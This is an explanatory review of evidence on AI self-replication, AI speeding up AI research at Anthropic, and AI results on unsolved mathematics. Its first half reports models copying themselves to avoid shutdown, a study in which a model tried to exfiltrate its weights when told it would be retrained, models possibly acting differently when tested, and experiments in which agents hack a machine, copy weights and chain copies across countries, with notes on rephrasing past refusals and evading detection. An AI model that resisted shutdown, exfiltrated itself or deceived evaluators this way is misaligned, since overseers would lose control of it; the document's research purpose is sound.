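For an AI to escape human control by copying itself to machines elsewhere, it would have to be able to copy itself and also try to. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, call these capability and propensity. Researchers test capability by telling a model to copy itself and recording how far it gets. They test propensity by giving it a different task and watching whether it copies itself anyway. Most studies so far have tested capability, but a model that copies itself when told to might never do so otherwise.

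### Copying to a machine the model can already use

*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reports tests at Fudan University in Shanghai of two models with about 70 billion parameters each. The researchers connected each model to a command line and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". A trial counted as a success only if a second copy was running at the end and did not depend on the first. Neither model refused in any trial. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five of ten.

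The failures were fairly basic. In three trials, Llama didn't work out what copying itself involved. Sometimes it started a dummy server instead of the model and treated that as the copy. In another failed trial, a system shut down the server running its own model because of a suspected conflict between two programs over the same connection.

The same group then tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They asked each system to set up a working copy of itself on a device it could already access. The system had to transfer its files, install any missing software and start the copy. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer, to 70% for one with 123 billion.

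OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models and reported that they could do only a few of the sub-tasks involved in replication. The Fudan results don't directly contradict this, because the companies scored separate skills, while Pan and colleagues tested the whole process but gave the system access to the target. Pan and colleagues also had to leave out models such as OpenAI's o1, because an agent that calls o1 over the internet can copy its own program, but the copy stops working if OpenAI switches off the server.

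### Separate skills

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers more of what an escaped system would need to do. Air and colleagues describe its four areas as obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them on new hardware, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, where the score is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a score of 50% would mean a success rate of about 7% per attempt. At that rate, a system that had to complete four tasks in a row, with one attempt at each, would succeed about once in 50,000 tries.

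A real agent could often retry a failed step, so its chances would be much better than that. But some mistakes can't be undone, such as setting off an alarm. Separate tests also can't show whether an agent loses track of what it is doing between stages.

According to Air and colleagues, models' scores on self-replication tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. These scores again measure how well models do when someone asks them to try.

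### Palisade's test of breaking in and copying

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade published their study in May 2026. As far as they know, it was the first in which a model broke into a machine and then copied itself onto it. The agent began each run on one machine, with no access to a second machine, the target. The target ran a web application that the researchers had built with one security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to break in, find login details and install a working copy of the model, along with the software that lets it act as an agent. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

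The Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not, because their weights are on their developers' servers, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies / runs without a refusal | Share of those runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 / 48 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 / 47 | 19% | 7% |
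| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 / 31 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 0 / 25 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 2 / 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 6 / 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 29 / 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 / 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 0 / 85 | 0% | 0% |
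| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B's | 12 / 36 | 33% | 15% |

The headline figures leave out runs in which the model refused, which makes sense for a test of capability because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. But some success rates fall sharply when refusals count as failures. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, and its rate falls from 33% to 15%. Refusals aren't a dependable safeguard. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against the first target, never against a second, and in 78% of runs against a third pair of targets. Air and colleagues found that describing the task differently could get round a refusal, and anyone who has a model's weights can train the refusals out of it.

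The increase in working copies from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance, and it came entirely from the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 gained full control of the target in all 36 runs, but transferred the weights in only eight and got a copy working in two. Opus 4.6 gained control in 35 of 36 runs, transferred the weights in all 35, and ended with 29 working copies. Opus 4.6 was therefore much better at installing and running another model. The test couldn't measure whether it was also better at breaking in, because the targets were already too easy for Opus 4.

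Air and colleagues write that the small Qwen3.6-27B "already matches" GPT-5.4, since both reached 33%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.4 had to install a model more than four times as large, and the two setups used different software and divided the work between agents differently. Qwen3.6-27B also had only 48 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%.

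The Claude results also don't show that Claude can escape. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to get its weights out of Anthropic's systems, which the experiment did not test. It instead left a weaker model on the target, one that had succeeded in only 19% of its own runs. An AI that spread this way would rely on a less capable model to continue after the first step.

### Chains of copies

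A copy is much more dangerous if it can make further copies. Air and colleagues first tested this by saving successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B and directing them at new targets. Excluding refusals, the success rate fell from 19% at the first machine to 9% at the second and 6% at the third. With one attempt at each step, a chain would reach the third machine about once in a thousand tries.

They then tried a chain of copies across rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine and did not intervene while the chain ran. The agent broke into the next machine, installed its own weights there, passed on the prompt and started the copy. The copy then did the same to the next machine. The chain crossed three machines in 2 hours and 41 minutes before the researchers stopped it. The last copy was working and could have continued.

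That is about 54 minutes per machine. If every copy kept running and made another at that pace, one copy would become about a thousand in nine hours. The Slammer worm would have needed less than two minutes for the same growth, but it was tiny, whereas Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes.

Low success rates would not necessarily stop the copies from spreading. Their number grows if each one makes more than one working copy, on average, before somebody shuts it down. At a 33% success rate, a copy would have to attack about three machines to make another, and at 6%, about 17. Whether the copies spread therefore depends on how many suitable machines each one can find and how long it has to attack them.

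Unlike microbes, the copies would not evolve as they spread. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a weight file is exact, so there is no variation for selection to work on. When the model's own output altered the weights between generations, the populations broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled. A copy can still change its plan when it meets an obstacle. In some Palisade runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of sending its own copy.

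### How easy the targets were

Each of Palisade's targets had one flaw and none of the usual protection, such as software that looks for intruders or people defending the machine. The applications stored login details for the whole machine, which real ones rarely do. The prompt gave the agent the target's address. For the chain, the researchers had set up each machine so that the same address led to the next target.

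The targets also needed suitable chips, which few machines on the internet have. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to this kind of spread outside a laboratory is probably finding machines that have such chips and that an agent could reach and break into, though they did not test this. They expect the obstacle to shrink as capable models get smaller and more companies install AI chips. They also did not tune the software or train the models for the task, so someone who did might get better results.

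Defenders could look for signs such as large file transfers and chips that suddenly become busy, but both are everyday events at companies that use AI. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion, whereas each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. That median comes from ordinary intrusions, though, and companies may be quicker to notice an intruder that uses all of an expensive AI server.

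### Copying without an instruction to copy

Some of the Fudan studies' results on avoiding shutdown sound alarming. In the 2024 version, the researchers had added code that detected the shutdown signal and instructed the model to replicate before it was shut down, and the model did so. In 2025, Pan and colleagues reported cases in which a system working on an unrelated task copied itself without an explicit instruction after detecting that people intended to shut it down.

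Shanghai AI Laboratory ran a larger test of this kind, described in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The lab gave 21 model versions, mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025, the job of keeping an online service available. The agent was itself part of the service, which ran on a cluster (a group of machines managed together). An automatic process kept shutting down running copies to free up resources. In its instructions, the lab warned the agent that this might happen and told it to take "appropriate measures", but did not mention replication.

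Eighteen of the 21 models started more copies in at least some runs, and six did so in every run. Most of them added copies to the group that the automatic process was cutting, where the new copies would be shut down too. Only seven completed the task in any run by setting up a separate group that the process did not touch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this most often, in 70% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 40%, but exceeded three copies in 90% of runs.

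This is weak evidence that the models were trying to preserve themselves. A human engineer with the same job would also start more copies of a service that kept losing them, and the new copies stayed on the same cluster, where an administrator could have deleted them. But the test supports one part of the instrumental convergence argument, because the agents copied themselves as a way to achieve an ordinary goal. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues summarise, some models held back from replicating when resources were short, and a threat of shutdown could make them start again despite a prohibition. That is more worrying than the newer result because an operator would rely on such a prohibition.

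In an experiment with a stronger provocation, cited by Air and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents stating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition, so its behaviour depended heavily on what the researchers had led it to expect. AISI, by contrast, reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, even as the models' skills improved.

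A model may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so it is less reassuring when a model doesn't try to copy itself in a test. Some models that did copy themselves may have done so because they thought the situation was an exercise.

More capable models aren't reliably more inclined to misuse their skills. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often in simulations where models could pursue harmful aims. They did not report on replication, but the same reasoning applies. If a model can copy itself very well but never tries to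 on its own initiative, the main danger is that a person tells it to.

### What a review of the evidence found

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, October 2026) rated autonomous replication "speculative". The review examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the right thing, whether it covered enough of it, and whether its findings would apply outside the laboratory.

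Only two of the 19 studies concerned replication. Uuk and colleagues counted the 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that AI systems can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Under their rules, one study on each side makes replication "speculative", a label that describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that replication is unlikely.

The two studies conflict less than the rating suggests. A model might well be able to install itself on a machine it can already use and still fail at some of the other things an escaped system would need to do. The results are compatible, but the rating presents them as opposite answers to one question.

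The review also doesn't cover Palisade's study, which came out nine months after Uuk and colleagues stopped collecting studies in August 2025. They designed their scoring so that others could add later work. Palisade's study would probably count as further weak evidence for replication, because Palisade tested the whole process on several model families but under artificial conditions. That might raise the rating to "weakly plausible", depending on whether two studies against one count as a clear majority.

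### Paying for hardware and surviving a search

In 2024, METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire their own resources and evade shutdown. None of these studies has shown a population of copies doing both. Some of RepliBench's tasks involve obtaining resources, but they are separate from its other tasks. In the other experiments, the researchers supplied the hardware, and nobody was looking for the copies.

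Each copy of the smaller Qwen models in Palisade's study needs one chip, which costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. A thousand copies would cost roughly $730,000 to $1.5 million a month. The copies would have to earn or steal that much and find companies willing to rent to them. They could avoid paying rent by staying on machines they had broken into, but then each owner would have a reason to remove them. A more capable model could presumably earn more, but it would need more expensive hardware.

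An active search would be harder to survive than the occasional loss of a copy. Once defenders found one copy, they could study how it got in, fix the flaw it used on other systems, and ask the companies that rent out chips to look for customers running the same files. The remaining copies would have to change their methods faster than the defenders could share what they learned. A copy could hide by doing very little, but then it would not earn money or make more copies.

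Uuk and colleagues point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions. Nobody should release a self-copying agent onto the internet to see whether people can catch it, although some agents have unintentionally been let out of test environments. Researchers could still run a closed contest in which the copies had to earn their budget while a team tried to remove them. AI companies have less reason to pay for this than they once did. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the capabilities that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer affects whether the company releases a model.

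## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The growth models were built with little direct evidence of how much AI already speeds up AI research, because most of that research happens inside companies that publish few details. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to its internal records and staff so METR could estimate the effect. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

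### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models and mostly used them to analyse the data.

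METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was about to slow it down. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the data it received, which included test scores for unreleased models, the compute used in training, past gains in efficiency, staff numbers, the amount of code people merged, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items and kept the most sensitive topics out of the interviews.

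The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased Anthropic models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October. Anyone working from public information would have missed Anthropic's latest progress.

### How much faster the models are improving

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models had risen before and since October 2025. If scores had been rising by 10 points a year, for example, a rate 1.9 times as high would mean 19 points a year.

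| Estimate | Current rate compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| METR's results with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement about Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

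The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR got a higher one because it included new models that Anthropic had not released.

The 95% interval covers only statistical uncertainty under one method, so the wider range from 1.1 to 2.9 better shows how much the answer depends on METR's choices. A value of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR's staff also disagreed, although most of those on the project came to think that the rate had roughly doubled.

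The figure for all developers is lower and harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its progress since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case comparing its models only with one another may be fairer.

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate in the example above were 13 points a year instead of 10, 19 points would be less than one and a half times normal. METR lists this as one reason its estimate could be too high. Another is that the index emphasizes tasks whose answers are easy to check, which is why METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks". A model could improve twice as fast at fixing a known bug in a program without improving twice as fast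 at choosing a research direction.

METR also says the estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen again recently and the index has sometimes risen more slowly than models' real-world effects.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR had thought a clear acceleration would be surprising. Ideas get harder to find, and much past progress came from using more compute, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably fast. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, was not the cause. Compute kept growing, but no faster than before.

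This helps show whether the large jump in capability when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview came simply from a bigger model, which outsiders couldn't determine in the spring. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that it might have, in which case progress might slow again once compute returned to its trend. The post reported finding no reliable compute estimates for recent models. METR had such estimates, but they still aren't public.

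METR's best guess is that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. It considers that number very uncertain, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company whose researchers work without AI, so it based its estimate on internal data, interviews and the lack of another convincing explanation.

If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would still be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. Its progress today would then be about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it. The doubling is relative to the past, while the 1.7 is relative to a present in which researchers have no AI. People often mix up these two comparisons when they make claims about AI speeding up research.

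### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls in October, those using the company's most capable model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double what staff had said a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort. Infobae notes that METR also distinguishes one person's gain from the company's. An engineer who asks an AI for ten charts that she would never have made by hand may feel ten times as productive, even if her project finishes no sooner.

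Even a real twelvefold gain could leave AI progress only about twice as fast, so the 12 doesn't measure the speed of AI progress. Davidson and Houlden's median assumption gives labour and experimental compute equal weight, so 12 times as much labour would multiply research effort by the square root of 12, or about 3.5. If half of past progress came from research and half from larger training runs, which haven't sped up, the overall rate would rise to about 2.2 times the old one, or less if researchers repeated one another's work. This calculation doesn't show that the polls are right.

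In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had said that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the survey, and past research showing that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's fourfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation. On one straightforward reading, it says, the figure means that the company would be equally happy to give up all AI help if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. It judges a gain that large very unlikely.

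Outside estimates from earlier in the year were lower. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before the Mythos Preview announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at the start of 2026 at about 1.4 times overall and 1.6 times at OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Featured Research* page describes a survey in which 349 technical workers gave median estimates that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of that gain too. These figures measure different things and come from people using different models, so the gap between them and the October polls doesn't show how fast productivity grew.

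Counting code is a way to measure productivity without asking people how productive they feel. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because the measure counts lines regardless of their quality.

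Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what the eightfold increase in code would imply if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. In every standard economic model he tried, researchers gained more than twofold from coding agents alone (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. For example, suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the amount of code raised to some power, with other work held fixed. Eight times as much code then doubles output if the power is one third, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if the power is one fifth. The estimated gain therefore depends heavily on how much of research is coding and on whether AI writes longer programs than a person would.

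### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. According to METR, the redactions covered "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster.

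Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the decision in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

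The argument that publishing the evidence would give others a roadmap is reasonable. If Anthropic has found a use of AI that doubles its research speed, publishing the method might double everyone's. But withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement more than METR thinks ideal. Mowshowitz thinks METR's case is stronger than the public version shows. That may be true, but METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

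METR's independence makes its assessment more valuable, even with large gaps, because Anthropic had a stake in how its progress looked. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* says METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation for this work. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, which gave it commercial reasons to want its progress to look fast, but it also had reasons not to look as if it had passed its own safety thresholds.

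### What the companies measure themselves

Anthropic gives each new model code that trains an AI and asks it to make the code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a useful test of skill at one part of AI research, and a program can check the result.

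But the rise from 3 to 52 exaggerates the practical benefit. A threefold speed-up removes two thirds of the running time, and a 52-fold speed-up removes 98%, so the newer model saves about another third of the original time. Anthropic's engineers would also have removed most of the waste from the company's own training code already, so a model that can speed up a test program 52-fold will not make the company's training runs 52 times as fast.

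According to the same article, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. All these figures are self-reported, and nobody outside the company has audited them.

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much they had contributed. If a model overrates its own contribution, or rates more generously than the previous version did, the share could rise without any change in who does the work.

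The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude had cut that time to zero while people did everything else at their old pace, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. So if AI accounts for most of METR's doubling, much of its contribution must come from helping people with work they still lead, or from improving the quality of their ideas.

Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. That could happen, but the data cover only a few months, and the remaining work may be harder to automate because companies tend to give AI the easiest work first.

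On 6 September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028.

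### Assistance and unaided research

METR's doubling came mainly from AI helping researchers. The Indian Express reports that people still control the process at Anthropic, and according to McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. However, METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

This is still weak recursion in Dean Ball's terms, because people direct the work. The measured acceleration is therefore better evidence of how capable a system might become before a conflict than of how quickly it could improve during one.

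Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) tested unaided research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had written the original papers judged the results and rejected both. A run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same result. Salvaggio's example of agents ignoring feedback came from this experiment.

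Two papers are a very small sample, and judges who have already answered a question may be hard on a different answer. Opus 4.8 was also less capable than the unreleased models METR studied in the autumn. But using unpublished papers kept the agents from finding the answers online, and having specialists judge the whole result tested the part of research that benchmarks tend to miss. Anthropic's code test and Kirgis's case studies are easy to reconcile if AI is now very good at carrying out experiments but still poor at deciding which ones to trust or abandon.

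It is hard to say how long that weakness in judgement would hold back self-improvement. If researchers can find a way for a program to score judgement, developers can train models on it, as they did with coding. Otherwise, researchers would still spend their days working out what results mean, even if AI made every experiment take almost no time or money.

### Whether the rate is still rising

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that AI progress had not kept accelerating, as it would have to in an intelligence explosion. He read models' scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks as flat.

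METR's data on Anthropic's unreleased models, published after Naam wrote, are a partial answer to this. Mowshowitz concedes that, judging only by public models, one could argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. He thinks the newer internal models rule that out. They at least make it less plausible, because including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, whereas after a one-off jump the estimate would have fallen over time.

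However, METR mainly compares the periods before and after October 2025, and this comparison doesn't show the rate rising steadily within the second period. A lasting change to a higher but constant speed could also give a figure near 1.9. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have increased further, but it treats them as a reason its estimate might be too low.

The assessment covers one company, so it doesn't address Naam's point about OpenAI's research tasks. It also doesn't fully settle a dispute about the index. Forecasting AI Futures had suggested that Anthropic might optimise its models for its own benchmarks, which would inflate their scores, and mentioned that Naam had rescaled the Mythos Preview score to correct for such differences. Constant inflation would cancel out when METR compared growth rates, but inflation that increased over time would look like acceleration. The lower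 figure for all developers' models is consistent with some increase in inflation.

The next year will be more informative about the self-improvement argument than the last year was. AI can speed up research once without meeting the growth models' condition for an explosion, which is r above 1. To show that the loop sustains itself, researchers would need to see faster progress produce AI that is better at research, and that AI speed up progress again, without a matching rise in staff or compute.

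METR found no strong signs of diminishing returns, and no major limit on algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This goes against the idea that compute bottlenecks are already holding Anthropic back, but METR says its view of these limits changed several times as it got more detailed information, and it isn't confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted much of the analysis, so economists can't use it to choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models.

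Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubling in speed is far from enough to establish that, because full recursive self-improvement also requires AI to take over the work that people still lead. METR concludes that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration, which seems about right given one year of data and no visible obstacle.

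### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

Companies use estimates like these to decide when their systems need stronger safeguards. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had less confidence in this judgement than before, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer measured all of the models' improvement.

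Anthropic had expressed more doubt in private. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. When METR did its own calculation with the private figures, one leading indicator came out at 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

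METR would not be surprised by any value from 1.3 to 3, so the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningless as a measurement. But it can matter a lot when a company has tied its decisions to a threshold of 2. If Anthropic waited for clear proof that it had passed the threshold, it might by then have been past it for months. A rule that took effect when the upper end of the plausible range reached 2 would give earlier warning but cause some false alarms.

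METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside METR's main assessment, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but says these models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. From her reading of METR's assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

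McCandlish did not say in his response whether he agreed with her. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where the company stands relative to its safety policy and what new precautions it is taking.

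## AI results on unsolved scientific problems

METR's doubling concerns research on AI itself. An AI that could also make discoveries in other fields would be dangerous in another way, because it could develop weapons, defences and methods that people had not prepared for. Vaccination beat smallpox because people could invent and the virus couldn't. If a hostile AI could invent much faster than people, humans would be closer to the virus's position. Comparing the two sides' soldiers, chips and power stations beforehand would then be a poor guide to who would win.

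People can also invent, with help from AI they trust, so a hostile system would need to make useful discoveries faster than they could and then apply them. The best evidence on the first requirement comes from mathematics, where AI systems settled some well-known open problems in 2026.

### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which can take months. They can also have it written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. SiliconANGLE (2026), reporting on ten results that OpenAI announced in the summer, explains that Lean either accepts or rejects a proof, so nobody has to trust the model that produced it. But a mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the open problem, and judge whether the result matters.

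For example, nobody has proved that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone typed "some even number" instead of "every even number", Lean would accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a complete proof.

Translating a proof into Lean can also take more work than writing it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an 18-page proof by an OpenAI model that became 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on an earlier theorem that nobody had translated.

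### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogues on a website. They range from neglected puzzles to questions central to a field. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a test for AI made up of the 68 unsolved problems, out of 652, that Bloom thought most interesting and difficult.

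Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. It had no internet access, but it could search 476,000 mathematics papers. It had to prove or disprove a Lean statement that Epoch AI had fixed in advance, so it couldn't succeed by proving an easier statement instead.

Four of the five models solved none of the problems. The fifth, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Epoch AI then made more attempts with larger budgets and different setups, which brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original test.

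The extra money helped less than one might expect. Astra solved its original two problems in all ten attempts and the other three in only some attempts. It failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining problems. Some of those failures may be due to the Lean requirement, since a model could find a proof but run out of money before it finished translating the proof into Lean.

These results were soon out of date. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a more capable model that OpenAI had not released. The count includes solutions from any source, with or without AI, and on any budget, so it isn't a model's score. But anyone who judged AI's abilities by Astra's 3% score in September would have badly underestimated what an AI company could already do in private.

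### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could break down, with the speed at some point growing without limit in a finite time. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, in which it said that its unreleased model had found a flow that breaks down. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. This setup matches one of the official versions of the problem, but the result leaves open whether a flow can break down without an outside force. OpenAI said it would not claim the prize.

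About 10,000 agents worked on the proof and finished it 88 hours after the first ones started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to produce and check the Lean version. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, or around 40 tokens a second each if all of them ran the whole time, and sent one another 2.7 million messages.

This suggests that copies of a model can combine their work on a very hard problem, despite Salvaggio's worry that they think too much alike. But OpenAI reports no comparison with a smaller group, and its staff did a lot of the organising. They gave groups different versions of the problem, encouraged them to try different approaches, moved agents from other problems, and used another AI tool to collect the best ideas and pass them on. A system fighting people would have to do this organising itself.

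The agents also started from human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to build a breakdown by combining infinitely many well-behaved flows. Their method needed a force that wasn't smooth, and fixing this was the remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, calls the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

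There is also a dispute about more recent work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI, including OpenAI's models, on closely related problems. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from the pair's work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before it was public, but says it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

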